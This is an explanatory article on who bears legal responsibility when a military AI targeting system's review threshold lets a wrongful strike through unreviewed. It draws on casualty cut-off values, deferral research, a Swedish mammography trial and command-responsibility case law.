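# Who is responsible when a review threshold lets a military AI error through

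## What a review threshold is and what command responsibility requires

Command responsibility is a doctrine of international law that makes superiors criminally liable for subordinates' crimes that they failed to prevent, repress or report. Courts developed it for commanders of human soldiers. Armed forces now also use AI decision-support systems, software that proposes or ranks options, such as targets, for the people who formally decide. The software produces outputs faster than those people can check them. One way to cope is a review threshold, a preset limit on a risk or confidence score that determines which outputs a person checks before use. Anything the threshold lets through is an unreviewed output. If an unreviewed output is wrong and civilians die because of it, a court faces an unusual kind of decision, because someone chose in advance that nobody would check that output.

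The pressure to check less comes from the volume of targets and data. Whitworth (2025), in *VADM Whitworth Delivers Keynote at 2025 GEOINT Symposium*, gave figures from the agency he then directed, the US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses satellite imagery for the armed forces. He said that a cell of 20 people using Maven, the US military's AI targeting software, had matched the performance of a cell of more than 2,000 in the Iraq war, and that Army leaders wanted units to choose or dismiss a thousand targets in an hour. Shared evenly among 20 people, that pace leaves each person 72 seconds per target. Whitworth's successor, Bredenkamp (2026), in *Defense Intelligence Enterprise Posture*, told Congress that the agency's intake of data would more than triple by fiscal year 2032, and that its analysts already use automatic detection to triage what they look at. Croxton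 (2026), in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*, quotes the Pentagon's AI chief as saying that the Maven Smart System had replaced "six, eight, ten" older military systems by September 2026.

### A worked example

In a hypothetical headquarters, an AI decision-support system proposes 1,000 targets a week. Each proposal includes a person's name, a location and a risk score. The software sends the riskiest proposals to reviewers, who look at the underlying intelligence and can reject them. The rest go straight to a strike cell, which plans the attack without rechecking the software's identification of the target. One week the software misidentifies a civilian as a fighter. The proposal gets a low risk score, no reviewer sees it, and a bomb kills the man and his family at home.

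Five people were involved in this strike. The developer built the system and the model that produces the score. The configuring officer, a member of the commander's staff, chose and entered the threshold value. The commander approved that value without looking at any particular target. The reviewer checks every proposal the software sends but never saw this one. The officer who ordered the strike saw the proposal and assumed that someone earlier in the process had confirmed who the man was. None of them wanted to kill civilians, and the software sorted the proposals as the configuring officer had set it to.

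### Scores, limits and the human in the loop

A confidence score is a model's estimate of how likely its answer is to be correct, for instance that the man in a video is a particular fighter. A risk score estimates how much could go wrong, and may combine doubt about identity with other factors, such as the number of civilians nearby. Low confidence or high risk is a reason to call in a person. If the review threshold is a risk score of 0.6, a proposal scoring 0.61 goes to a reviewer and one scoring 0.59 does not. Both scores are estimates, and a confidence of 0.94 can be read as an error rate of about six in a hundred only if someone has tested the system on comparable cases and found that rate.

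A 2026 article on The Cove, the Australian Army's site for professional discussion, illustrates how such a number reaches an officer. In its scenario, a coalition partner's model sends a recommendation at 02:47 with a confidence of 0.94. The officer has 90 seconds to authorise the strike, of which the legal officer gets 30. Among other proposals, the article suggests a "second pair of eyes" rule, under which a second authority must agree to any AI-recommended strike above a defined threshold, such as a given probability of civilian harm. That threshold adds a second person to a decision that already involves one, whereas the threshold in the worked example determines whether anyone checks the target's identity at all.

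Lawyers usually classify weapons by the human's role in using them. *Autonomous Cyber Weapons and Command Responsibility* (Buchan and Tsagourias, 2020) describes autonomy as a continuum, with the human "in", "on" or "out of" the loop. When a person approves every output, the human is in the loop, and an investigator can examine each approval afterwards. A fully autonomous weapon selects and attacks a target with no further human step. A review threshold fits neither description. In the worked example, a person orders every strike, so on paper the human is always in the loop, but the human was out of the loop when the system determined whether this man was a fighter, which was the question that mattered. US policy on autonomous weapons requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but that phrase doesn't specify at which step the judgment has to happen.

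### An older limit: the casualty cut-off value

Commanders were setting limits in advance well before they had AI. Until 2018 the US military used a non-combatant casualty cut-off value, a number of expected civilian casualties above which a strike needed approval from a higher rank. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015) describes the procedure. An analyst estimates civilian casualties from the population density, the area the weapon would affect and a casualty factor of either 1.0 or 0.25, which is the share of people there likely to become casualties. With a factor of 0.25, twelve people in a building count as three casualties. If the estimate is higher than the cut-off value, the target goes up to the Secretary of Defense or the President, unless the rules of engagement for the operation delegate the decision. Those two officials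 also set the cut-off value, and if they give no guidance, the senior commander for the region may set one.

The number determined the rank needed to approve a strike. A former senior military lawyer described it in BuzzFeed News' *This Is How The U.S. Decides How Many People It Can Kill* as "a way of deciding who can approve the attack". A strike above the number could still go ahead.

Peter Gersten, a retired Air Force officer, told Defense Daily how the practice began. On 7 October 2001 the crew of an armed drone had the Taliban leader Mullah Omar in view. A lawyer at Central Command, the US headquarters for the region, stopped the strike because nobody could prove that the four people around him were not civilians. Some months later Central Command held a conference to agree on bystander limits in advance, so that a commander with a limit of six could strike without that argument if four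 bystanders were on the screen. This is one participant's recollection, but it suggests that the limit was meant to speed up strikes at least as much as to restrain them.

The documented values vary. The limit was 30 in Iraq in 2003. Military Times' *New rules allow more civilian casualties in air war against ISIS* (2016) reports that it reached 26 for some targets in Iraq during the surge that began in 2007, and was nine in Afghanistan in 2010. BuzzFeed News reports a value as low as one for the Afghan surge. Both Afghan figures may be right, since separate operations and even separate targets could have their own values. Against the Islamic State, the value was usually zero at first. From late 2015, officers could accept up to ten civilian deaths in several areas. Some of these areas may have been as small as a city block, and the permission might last only hours.

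In the same period, the Pentagon handed more of the approvals down from Central Command to Sean MacFarland, the general running the war. Referring a decision to a higher rank is a weak check if the higher rank never refuses. Gersten, who served under MacFarland, recalled waking the head of Central Command at night to ask for an allowance of 15 and getting a yes "100 times out of 100".

The cut-off value's weak point was its reliance on estimates, because it limited only the deaths that planners expected. In March 2015 a US strike on a checkpoint at Hatra, in Iraq, probably killed four civilians, one of them a child, although the cut-off value for the operation was zero. The Joint Chiefs of Staff had warned commanders not to treat the estimates as "ground truth, an exact science, or flawless data". Marc Garlasco, a former Pentagon targeting specialist, told Defense Daily that after ground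 investigations stopped in 2015, nobody compared predicted deaths with actual ones. The Pentagon dropped the value in 2018, and a spokesman said it had been neither effective nor useful. Chris Woods of Airwars, a group that counts civilian casualties, disagreed, saying there was strong evidence that lower values were associated with less harm.

The cut-off value is only a partial precedent for AI review thresholds. An armed force chose a number beforehand and used it to determine who would look at a strike. But below the cut-off value an officer still had to approve the strike, and identifying the target was a separate job. The Joint Chiefs reworded a question in the 2015 method to make clear that identification was not primarily the estimating analyst's task. In the worked example, the threshold governs identification itself, and below it no person identifies the target.

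### Intelligence that no person has checked

Unreviewed outputs already circulate in at least one large intelligence agency. In June 2025 Whitworth said that the NGA was sending out entirely machine-generated intelligence products in which "no human hands actually participate" (Breaking Defense, *‘No human hands’*). A software-generated label on each product shows whether a machine analysed the image, distributed the result or did both. The readers include combatant commanders, and Whitworth wanted them to know what they were looking at so they could ask further questions.

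This confirms that the agency releases some products without human review, but not that it uses a review threshold. Whitworth described no score that decides which products go out this way, and he added that a human may still need to double-check in targeting, warning and navigation safety. The label matters for responsibility because a commander who reads "machine-generated" on a report has notice that nobody checked it. The strike officer in the worked example had no such notice. The agency has since gone further in the same direction. Breaking Defense's *AI blueprint coming soon to NGA to help operationalize GEOINT* (2026) reports that the agency's new director announced a plan in May 2026 for becoming an "AI first organization".

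### The doctrine in outline

Someone who knowingly attacks civilians, or orders others to, is guilty as a perpetrator, so a prosecutor doesn't need to rely on command responsibility. Command responsibility applies to superiors who did nothing when they had a duty to act. In an advisory note, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) compares this to killing a person by withholding food, where the omission is the offence.

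The main treaty text is Additional Protocol I, which states added to the Geneva Conventions in 1977. Article 87 obliges commanders to prevent breaches by their subordinates and, where necessary, to suppress and report them. Under Article 86(2), a subordinate's breach does not absolve superiors if they knew of it, or had information from which they should have known, and did not take all feasible measures against it. The United Nations Security Council wrote a similar rule into Article 7(3) of the statute of the Yugoslavia tribunal, which it created in 1993 to try crimes from the wars there. Article 28 of the Rome Statute, the 1998 treaty behind the International Criminal Court, sets separate rules for military commanders and other superiors. The texts differ most in what the superior must have known.

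| Provision | Superiors covered | Knowledge required |
|---|---|---|
| Additional Protocol I, Article 86(2) | All | Knew, or "had information which should have enabled them to conclude" that a breach was under way or coming |
| Yugoslavia tribunal, Article 7(3) | All | Knew or "had reason to know" |
| Rome Statute, Article 28(a) | Military commanders and people effectively acting as such | Knew or "should have known" |
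| Rome Statute, Article 28(b) | Other superiors, mostly civilians | Knew, or "consciously disregarded information which clearly indicated" the crimes |

From these texts come the elements that a prosecutor has to prove, here with the difficulty that each one raises in the worked example:

1. The accused was a superior with effective control, the material ability to prevent or punish the crimes of subordinates. The commander plainly has that over the strike officer. Whether anyone can have a subordinate made of software is another matter.
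2. A subordinate committed an underlying crime, or was about to. The strike officer made a mistake about who the man was, and a mistake may not be a crime.
3. The superior had actual or constructive knowledge, the latter being knowledge that the law imputes to someone who had reason to know or should have known. The commander knew nothing about this family, but may have known that the system makes errors.
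4. The superior failed to take the necessary and reasonable measures to prevent or repress the crime, or to report it to the authorities. A lower threshold would have put more proposals in front of reviewers. It would also have cost time.
5. Under the Rome Statute only, the crime came about "as a result of" the superior's failure to exercise control properly. Buchan and Tsagourias treat this requirement of causation as something Article 28 introduced.

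The standard in the last row of the table makes civilians harder to convict. Suppose whoever approved the threshold value had a test report in their office but never read it, and the report showed a high miss rate, the share of wrong outputs that the threshold fails to send to a reviewer. A prosecutor could argue that a military commander should have known what the report said. That argument fails against a civilian official in a defence ministry, because a person cannot consciously disregard a report without being aware of what it indicates. The prosecutor must also show that the crimes concerned activities within the official's effective responsibility and control. Anya and Olorunfemi point out in *Superior Responsibility Under the ICC Statute* that older instruments held military and civilian superiors to the same "know or had reason to know" standard. The difference matters here because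 civilians in ministries and companies may well have a say in how the software sorts its outputs.

The text that applies depends on the court. The United States has ratified neither Additional Protocol I nor the Rome Statute, but the ICRC's *Command responsibility and failure to act* treats the basic rule as customary law in both international and internal conflicts. National law is patchy even among the Rome Statute's members. Of the 123 states then party to the treaty, the Case Matrix Network's *Command Responsibility* counted at least 16 that had adopted all or many of the requirements of Article 28(a), and at least 50 others that had some provision for punishing commanders.

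### Criminal, disciplinary, moral and state responsibility

All of this concerns criminal responsibility. Before a court can convict a named person, the prosecutor must prove every element of the crime, including the mental element (the intent, knowledge or recklessness that the crime requires). Criminal responsibility is the hardest kind to establish, and a commander can escape it and still have broken the law. The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law's *Duty of commanders* states that a commander may violate humanitarian law through conduct that is not a war crime under the Rome Statute, because the two sets of duties are separate.

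The armed forces enforce disciplinary responsibility internally. A superior can reprimand the configuring officer for choosing a value without testing it, or relieve the commander for approving that value, without having to show that a war crime took place. Article 86 includes the phrase "penal or disciplinary responsibility".

Under the law of state responsibility, a state answers for what its armed forces do. If the strike broke international law, the state owes reparation whether or not a court could convict any of the five people. Payment does not establish that any of them was at fault.

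Moral responsibility concerns who deserves blame, and no court decides it. People can deserve blame for things the law does not punish, as when the strike officer privately doubted the target and kept quiet. A soldier may also be disciplined for a lapse that few people would hold against him. Philosophers use the term responsibility gap for a harm that someone seemingly ought to answer for, but for which nobody can fairly be held responsible. A claim that the family's death falls into such a gap means little until one knows which of these four kinds of responsibility is supposed to be missing.

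## How an error gets past the threshold

The man in the worked example died because the software gave his proposal a low risk score and no reviewer saw it. A wrong output can reach the strike cell in five ways, and they lead back to different people:

- The software gives a wrong output a safe score.
- Nobody calibrated the score, or it has drifted since someone did.
- Someone loosened the threshold value to keep up with the tempo.
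- A reviewer saw the output and approved it without real scrutiny.
- The software and the reviewer relied on the same false record.

### Errors that no reviewer sees

A wrong output can get a safe score even when the score works as designed. Of every hundred outputs with a well-tested confidence of 0.94, about six are wrong, and if only outputs below 0.9 go to a reviewer, all six pass without review. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* measures a similar problem in breast screening. It compares two versions of a system that scores mammograms (breast X-rays) from 1 to 10. Some cancers are found between screening rounds, after a scan that raised no alarm. Each version gave the top score of 10 to only about 45% of those scans. Some of the other cancers may not have been visible on the scan.

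Calibration means checking scores against observed error rates. Bo (2025), in *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, points out that any accuracy rate comes from a sample of data and may not hold in new circumstances, which war keeps producing. A software update can also shift scores, even when circumstances stay the same. The newer version of the mammography system gave its top score to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had found, up from 87.1%. That was an improvement, but if an officer kept an old threshold after such an update, it would filter cases differently than before.

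Drift is hard to notice because it does its damage in outputs that nobody reviews. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) studies systems that pass a language model's uncertain answers to human experts. Such a system gets feedback on whether an answer was right only if an expert reviews it. If a few early results make answers at some confidence level look more accurate than they are, the system stops sending those answers for review and never gets the feedback that would have corrected the mistake. The paper's algorithm deals with this by assuming the lowest accuracy consistent with the evidence until experts have reviewed enough answers.

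Loosening the threshold is simpler. With a risk score, this means raising the threshold, say from 0.6 to 0.7, so that fewer proposals go to reviewers. If the number of proposals doubles and staff can still handle only 200 a week, the threshold has to rise until they review one proposal in ten instead of one in five. The closest documented precedent is the US casualty cut-off value, which rose during the war against the Islamic State. That rise is evidence only that armed forces relax limits during a war.

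### Errors that a reviewer sees and passes

Bo quotes a report by the Israeli outlet *+972 Magazine* on Lavender, an AI system that marked people in Gaza as targets. One source said personnel often gave each target about 20 seconds before authorising a bombing, just to make sure the target was male. *Human oversight won’t solve AI warfare’s risks* (Keating, 2026) cites the same outlet as reporting that the system made errors up to 10% of the time.

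According to *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI*, radiologists need only 30 to 60 seconds to read a screening mammogram, so a 20-second review isn't absurd in itself. But a radiologist examines the image where a tumour would appear, whereas checking that a target is male cannot reveal that he is a civilian. Automation bias, the tendency to over-trust automated advice, makes a cursory check even more likely. Bo also uses the idea of a forced error, a human mistake that earlier conditions in the system made inevitable. A mistake by a reviewer with 20 seconds and one thing to check fits that description fairly well.

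A careful reviewer can still miss an error if the record is false. On the first day of the Iran war in 2026, a US strike hit an elementary school in Minab and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. Keating writes that the likely cause was outdated data in the targeting system, Maven. If a database lists a school as a military site, nothing in the data would lead the software to give the target a worrying score, and a reviewer who checks the same database will see the target confirmed. No threshold setting would fix this, so the reviewer needs a second source. Palantir, which makes Maven, responded with upgrades meant to make the system recheck its underlying intelligence before it recommends anything.

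The false record may come from AI. In September 2026 CNN reported that US forces had prepared to board a Chinese ship because of an intelligence report that it was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. An analyst using AI had misidentified the cargo, and military planes were in the air before anyone discovered the error. How the analyst used the AI is not public. But anyone who later checked the plan against the intelligence report would have found that they matched.

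### A week in numbers

In the worked example, whose figures are illustrative, 50 of 1,000 outputs are wrong. The threshold sends 200 outputs to review, including 40 of the wrong ones, and the reviewers catch 32 of those. So 18 errors reach the strike cell. Nobody checked ten of them, and a reviewer approved the other eight.

Ten of the 50 wrong outputs never went to a reviewer, so the miss rate is 20%. Those ten make up only 1.25% of the 800 unreviewed outputs. Both figures are correct, but someone defending the threshold will quote the 1.25% and a critic will quote the 20%.

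If the reviewers reject only the 32 errors they catch, they approve 168 outputs, and eight of these, or nearly 5%, are wrong. An approved output is then almost four times as likely to be wrong as one that nobody reviewed, because the difficult cases were sent to review. A strike officer would therefore be mistaken to trust approved outputs more than unreviewed ones.

Suppose the commander worries about the ten unseen errors and widens review to 500 outputs with the same staff. Reviewers who had ten minutes for each output now have four. Assume they catch half of the wrong outputs.

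| | 200 outputs reviewed | 500 outputs reviewed |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs in the queue | 40 | 48 |
| Wrong outputs that reviewers catch | 32 | 24 |
| Errors that pass after review | 8 | 24 |
| Errors that pass unseen | 10 | 2 |
| All errors that pass | 18 | 26 |
| Miss rate | 20% | 4% |

Sending more outputs to review has let more errors through. The longer queue contains eight more wrong outputs, and reviewers catch four of them, but they now catch only 20 of the 40 that were already in the queue, down from 32. To break even, they would have to catch two-thirds of the wrong outputs in the longer queue. The miss rate still falls from 20% to 4%, so a headquarters that tracked only that rate would record the change as a success.

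How far the catch rate falls depends on the people and the task. In *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026) model reviewers whose accuracy rises as they warm up and then drops as cases accumulate. One of their curves starts at 80%, peaks at 95% and declines towards 50%. The reviewers are simulated and the curves are based on psychological research, so the curves make the assumption in the table plausible but don't confirm it. The researchers also cite a radiologist who made a critical misdiagnosis after reading 162 cases in a day, when a typical load is 50. They write that existing deferral systems keep the same threshold for a whole session, however tired the human is. Their own method hands more cases back to the AI as the reviewer tires, which in a headquarters would mean more unreviewed outputs towards the end of a shift.

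A real headquarters wouldn't know at first that 1.25% of its unreviewed outputs were wrong. It could find out by having someone check a random sample, but errors this rare are slow to show up. A weekly sample of 80 of the 800 would contain one wrong output on average, but in about one week in three it would contain none, and the unreviewed outputs would appear to be free of errors.

### When a review is worth its cost

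There is a standard way to decide which outputs deserve a reviewer's time. Let p be the chance that the output is wrong, r the chance that the reviewer catches the error, H the harm if a wrong output goes forward, and C the cost of a review. Review the output when

p × r × H > C.

C. K. Chow worked out the basic idea for pattern-recognition machines in a 1970 paper on the trade-off between errors and rejections. A machine with a reject option can decline to classify an item and leave it to another procedure, typically review by a person. Under Chow's rule, as stated in *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (Fumera, Roli and Giacinto, 2000), the machine rejects an item if the probability of its most likely class is below a threshold T. Hellman and Raviv (1970) note in *Probability of Error, Equivocation, and the Chernoff Bound* that the best T depends on the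 relative losses from an error and a rejection. If an error causes a loss of H and a rejection a loss of C, then T = 1 − C/H. When the loss from an error is a hundred times the loss from a rejection, T is 0.99, and the machine should classify an item only if its most likely class has a probability of at least 99%.

Chow's proof assumes that the machine's probabilities are exactly right. Fumera and colleagues showed that when the probabilities are wrong, there may be no single value of T that restores the best trade-off. They proposed a separate threshold for each class, which beat a single threshold on satellite-style images of English farmland with five types of ground cover. The test somewhat overstates the benefit, because they tuned the thresholds on the same images they used to measure accuracy. Even so, a headquarters that uses one value for vehicles, buildings and people should want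 evidence that the score means the same thing for all three.

Chow's rule treats the cost of a rejection as fixed. Later research on selective prediction (models that abstain when unsure) and on deferral to humans examines more closely what happens after the machine declines to answer. Saketos and colleagues arrive at a threshold of the same form, except that C becomes the marginal cost of one more review, including the delay it adds to the queue. The right threshold therefore changes with the backlog. In their tests on medical exam questions, taking the queue into account was essential whenever the experts couldn't keep up. On this view, loosening a threshold under pressure can be the best available use of scarce reviewers.

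Two features of their model fit war badly. The experts in it are always right, so r is 1, and when the queue is full, the AI's answer goes out unreviewed. A headquarters with a full queue can also leave the target alone until someone has time to look.

Applying the rule to the example shows that widening the queue lets through more errors than it prevents. Of the 300 outputs that the commander adds, eight are wrong, and the reviewers catch four of them. But the extra reviews take time from the others, so twelve errors get through that the reviewers would otherwise have caught. If the errors are equally harmful, no value of H can justify the wider queue, however highly the commander values civilian lives. Considered alone, the extra reviews would seem worthwhile if the harm from an error were more than 75 times the burden of a review, but that calculation leaves out the twelve errors. More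 reviewers or fewer proposals would help. Where the reviewer has only the same false record as the software, r is close to zero and the review has almost no value at any H.

### Who chooses the harm figure

Saketos and colleagues assume that the decision maker already knows H, the harm an error does. In the hypothetical headquarters, nobody has written down a value for H, but the configuring officer implied one by entering 0.6.

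Reviewing all 800 unreviewed outputs at ten minutes each would take 133 hours a week, the work of three or four more people. If they caught errors as reliably as the present reviewers do, they would find eight of the ten errors, or one for about every 17 hours of work. A wrong output in this example can kill a family. By the cost rule, leaving the 800 unreviewed makes sense only if a wrong output does less harm than 17 hours of a reviewer's time is worth.

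The configuring officer can fairly reply that no more reviewers were available. In that case, whoever set the number of staff and weekly targets did more to determine the harm figure than the officer did. The commander who approved the threshold may have decided both numbers, or neither. If the software came with a default threshold and nobody changed it, the developer chose the threshold. Review also has military disadvantages, since it delays strikes on real fighters and a tired reviewer may reject a correct output. An officer can include these disadvantages in C, but then someone has to decide how much a missed fighter counts relative to a dead civilian.

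Bo finds no agreement among states, and no clear understanding, of how much error is tolerable in autonomous weapons, and asks whether an error rate of 50%, or 70%, would make a weapon inherently indiscriminate. Those rates are so far above the 1.25% in the example that the disagreement can't be about small adjustments. Secrecy makes the disagreement harder to settle, because armed forces publish little about how often human targeting goes wrong, which leaves no baseline for judging the machine.

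### A measured case: breast screening in Sweden

Medicine has tested a review threshold in a randomized trial, which no armed force is known to have done. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial, which randomly assigned 105,934 women at four Swedish sites to two groups between April 2021 and December 2022. In the control group, two radiologists read each scan without AI, which is standard practice in Europe. In the other group, an AI system gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read the scans that scored 10.

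The developers had calibrated the software to put about a tenth of scans in each score band, but in the trial the top band held 7.2%, so a hospital would do somewhat fewer double readings than planned. Even a carefully prepared score can work differently in use. When the software failed to process a scan, it got the standard double reading, so a technical fault led to more human attention. The worked example doesn't specify what happens to a proposal with no score, and a configuring officer would have to decide that too.

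Radiologists did 44.2% fewer readings in the AI group and found more cancers, 6.4 per 1,000 women against 5.0 in the control group. The rate of false alarms was about the same. Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*, counted interval cancers to measure what screening had missed. These are cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnosed within two years of a scan or before the next round. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the control group. Screening caught 80.5% of all cancers with AI and 73.8% without it. Specificity was 98.5% in both groups, meaning that 98.5% of women without cancer were correctly cleared.

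ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) presents the interval cancers as a 12% reduction. That is too strong. The counts were 82 and 93, a difference that chance could easily produce. The trial was designed to show that the AI group would do no more than 20% worse, and it did show that, though the upper end of the statistical range was 18% worse. The gain in the share of cancers caught is on firmer ground. According to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*, many Swedish regions have already started to use the method.

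The result doesn't mean that reading scans less carefully improves detection, because the software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists and showed them the risk score as they read. Hernström and colleagues hoped that the score would make them more alert to high-risk scans and less prone to false alarms on low-risk ones. The trial measured the threshold and this help together, so their effects can't be separated. It also covered only one country, one type of mammography machine and one AI system. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* pools MASAI with two other prospective studies but advises against using the combined figure, because the three were designed to answer different questions.

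The most important difference for war is that at least one radiologist read every scan, so the Swedish threshold worked like the "second pair of eyes" rule. MASAI therefore supports using a score to decide which cases get extra scrutiny, but not releasing targets that nobody has checked.

The settings also differ in ways that favour the hospital. Most of the trial's 16 radiologists read more than 5,000 scans a year. Nobody in screening is trying to deceive the software, whereas fighters hide and imitate civilians. A false alarm in screening leads to further tests before anyone treats the woman, but a false identification in the worked example leads straight to a strike. The Swedish researchers could also count the cancers that screening had missed, because doctors diagnosed those women when they later fell ill. An armed force that doesn't investigate on the ground after its strikes may never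 learn that a man it killed was a civilian, and will then keep counting the proposal to strike him as correct.

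## Effective control: who commands whom when software sorts the work

The commander in the worked example approved a threshold value, and the software applied it to every proposal that week. Command responsibility requires more than this slight resemblance to an order and its execution, because the accused must have had effective control over whoever committed the crime. A court therefore has to decide who counts as a subordinate before it considers what the commander knew or did.

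### What effective control means

Effective control is standardly defined as the material ability to prevent or punish subordinates' crimes. The definition comes from a case about Čelebići, a prison camp in Bosnia where staff abused detainees in 1992. The Yugoslavia tribunal adopted it on appeal and held that it does not matter how the superior exercises control (ICTY, 2001). Zdravko Mucić had no letter appointing him commander of the camp, but the judges upheld the finding that he was its superior because he controlled the guards, arranged transfers of detainees and had the authority to release them. A court may presume that an appointed commander has effective control, but the defence can rebut that presumption with evidence.

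The prosecutors wanted a looser test for another accused, Zejnil Delalić. They argued that a person with "substantial influence" over the perpetrators could be liable even if the perpetrators were not subordinates. The judges rejected this argument because they found too little support in state practice and earlier judgments for basing criminal liability on influence alone.

The International Criminal Court (2016) adopted nearly the same test in the trial of Jean-Pierre Bemba. He led the MLC, a Congolese armed movement that sent about 1,500 soldiers to the Central African Republic in 2002 to help its president fight rebels. The soldiers murdered, raped and pillaged. The trial judges replaced the Yugoslavia tribunal's reference to punishing crimes with one to repressing them, and also counted an ability to refer the crimes to the authorities. They listed ten factors that may indicate effective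 control. The International Criminal Court (2018) reversed the conviction on appeal, with two judges dissenting, but the majority did not rule on effective control. Lawyers still use the list, which the trial judges had compiled from earlier cases. It is a guide to evidence and does not require a set number of factors. IRMCT's *Indicators of effective control*, an entry in the case-law database of the body that took over from the Yugoslavia and Rwanda tribunals, quotes appeal judges saying that no definitive list exists.

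### Bemba's ten indicators in the worked example

The table applies each indicator to the commander's power over the software and over the staff (the configuring officer, the reviewer and the strike officer).

| Indicator | Power over the software | Power over the staff |
|---|---|---|
| Official position and actual tasks | The software has no rank | Outranks all three |
| Power to issue orders | Can have its settings changed | Can order extra checks or stop strikes |
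| Capacity to ensure compliance | It applies whatever value someone enters | Can inspect work and enforce orders |
| Power to change the command structure | Can route its outputs to another cell | Can move people between cells |
| Power to promote, replace, remove, discipline or investigate | Can replace, remove or audit it | Can do most or all of these |
| Authority to send forces into fighting and withdraw them | Can switch it on or off | Yes |
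| Control over the means to wage war | It is one of the means | Decides which tools the staff may use |
| Control over finances | Depends on who holds the contract | Limited in a state's army |
| Representing the forces to outsiders | Meaningless | Possible, rarely important |
| Representing the movement's ideology | Meaningless | Rarely important |

About half of the indicators have some technical counterpart, but Buchan and Tsagourias conclude that most of them apply to autonomous cyber weapons, since a commander can instruct, monitor, replace or withdraw such a weapon. Spadaro (2023), in *A Weapon is No Subordinate*, calls the indicators "largely anthropocentric" and points out that commanders decide whether to replace or withdraw every weapon. Even a howitzer, which nobody considers a subordinate, would meet many of the indicators in this table.

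The indicator about the means to wage war is awkward for Buchan and Tsagourias. The Bemba judges gave weapons and communications equipment as examples of those means, so they treated a weapon as something a superior uses to control people. Targeting software easily fits that description, because a commander who can cut the strike cell off from the software has one more way to control the cell.

The last three indicators suit the leader of an armed movement, who may pay the troops and speak for the cause. A general in a regular army could lack all three and still clearly be in command.

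### Can a machine be a subordinate?

Buchan and Tsagourias wrote about cyber weapons that select their own targets inside an enemy's networks. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Soldiers make their own decisions, but they do so within a system of orders, training, supervision and correction.
2. An autonomous weapon also makes its decisions within such a system.
3. Commanders run that system by technical means for weapons and by personal and institutional means for soldiers. The relationship is analogous all the same.
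4. A weapon can therefore be a subordinate, and the commander can be liable for what it does if the control is effective.

Stuxnet, the computer worm that wrecked centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear plant, could not communicate with its operators once inside. Buchan and Tsagourias accept that control over such a weapon is questionable. They argue that a weapon behaving unexpectedly is still executing its order and has only processed the information differently, so they don't regard this as disobedience. Control is clearly absent when a "rogue" weapon pursues a goal of its own outside the commander's framework.

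By this standard the threshold software is under excellent control, since it sorts proposals exactly as the configuring officer set it to and the commander can have it switched off. But a spreadsheet would also meet this standard, and the analogy with soldiers depends on the weapon making independent decisions. The more predictable a program is, the less it resembles a soldier. Unlike a cyber weapon, which carries out the attack itself, the threshold software left a proposal out of a queue, and a human officer ordered the bombing.

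Spadaro replies that only people can be subordinates in law. Additional Protocol I requires commanders to supervise members of the armed forces and "other persons under their control". The Rome Statute covers crimes by "forces" and "subordinates", and gives the court jurisdiction only over natural persons. She adds that each superior delegates authority to another responsible human and keeps a duty to oversee that person, and that an object cannot take on a duty. She also argues that effective control means being able to perform a superior's duties, which include disciplining offenders or referring them to prosecutors, and that nobody can do either to a machine. She cites a study in which Dutch defence personnel attributed more agency to an autonomous weapon than to a drone with a human operator, but argues that such perceptions do not make a weapon a soldier in law.

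The argument from punishment is the weaker part of this. The Čelebići test requires the ability to prevent *or* punish crimes. Appeal judges in the Perišić case held, in a passage that the Case Matrix Network reproduces, that proving effective control does not necessarily require an ability to prevent the crime. If a superior who can only punish crimes may have effective control, Buchan and Tsagourias can fairly ask why a superior who can only prevent them should not. They also note that the Bemba judges gave "repress" meanings such as "restrain" and "hold back", and a commander can restrain software by reprogramming it.

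The argument from wording is stronger. In another case on the same Case Matrix Network page, trial judges described the test as the ability to prevent the crime or punish "the criminally responsible subordinate". Software cannot be criminally responsible, so under that wording the subordinate must be a person.

A drawback of Spadaro's reading is that a commander who replaces ten human screeners with software has ten fewer subordinates whose crimes could lead to the commander's conviction. She accepts that the doctrine of command responsibility does little to close gaps in responsibility, but thinks it still applies when a developer, programmer or operator commits a crime with an autonomous weapon and that person's superior failed to prevent or repress it.

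### The "digital subordinates" proposal

Scharf and Bazzy (2026), in *Criminal Accountability for AI-Generated War Crimes*, write about AI decision-support systems such as Lavender, so their proposal comes closest to the worked example. They start from the claim that software that filters targets in advance moves discretion from the battlefield commander to the people who set its "logic, thresholds, and training data". In their view, those people take part in targeting even if they are far from the fighting.

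Scharf and Bazzy want courts to treat the AI as a "digital subordinate", which the commander must "train" through proper design and testing, and then monitor. Because the AI has no intent of its own, discipline would fall on its "human counterpart". They also want courts to treat developers, procurement officers and operators as de facto commanders, each with authority over a different layer of the system, and to hold them to the "should have known" standard. They think judges can do this by adapting existing doctrine, without new treaty rules. They combine this approach with a theory of accessory liability for "digital co-perpetrators".

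Their claim about discretion describes the configuring officer well, since that officer determined, by entering 0.6, that nobody would check the man who died. The idea of a digital subordinate adds less, because if discipline falls on a human counterpart, the commander already has a human subordinate whom the ordinary doctrine covers. The duties to test and monitor do not depend on calling the software a subordinate either, since a commander can owe them for any weapon.

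The extension to developers and procurement officers is a much bigger step. A developer may shape thousands of targeting decisions and still be unable to stop or punish a single strike officer. The developer has influence, which the ICTY held to be insufficient. According to the Case Matrix Network, the judges who tried Dario Kordić, a Bosnian Croat politician, found that he had "tremendous influence and power" and at times even issued orders to troops, but that he lacked effective control. A procurement officer who signed a software contract has far less power over the troops than Kordić had. Buchan and Tsagourias, who are willing to call a weapon a subordinate, still exclude manufacturers, developers and the officials who authorise weapons for military use.

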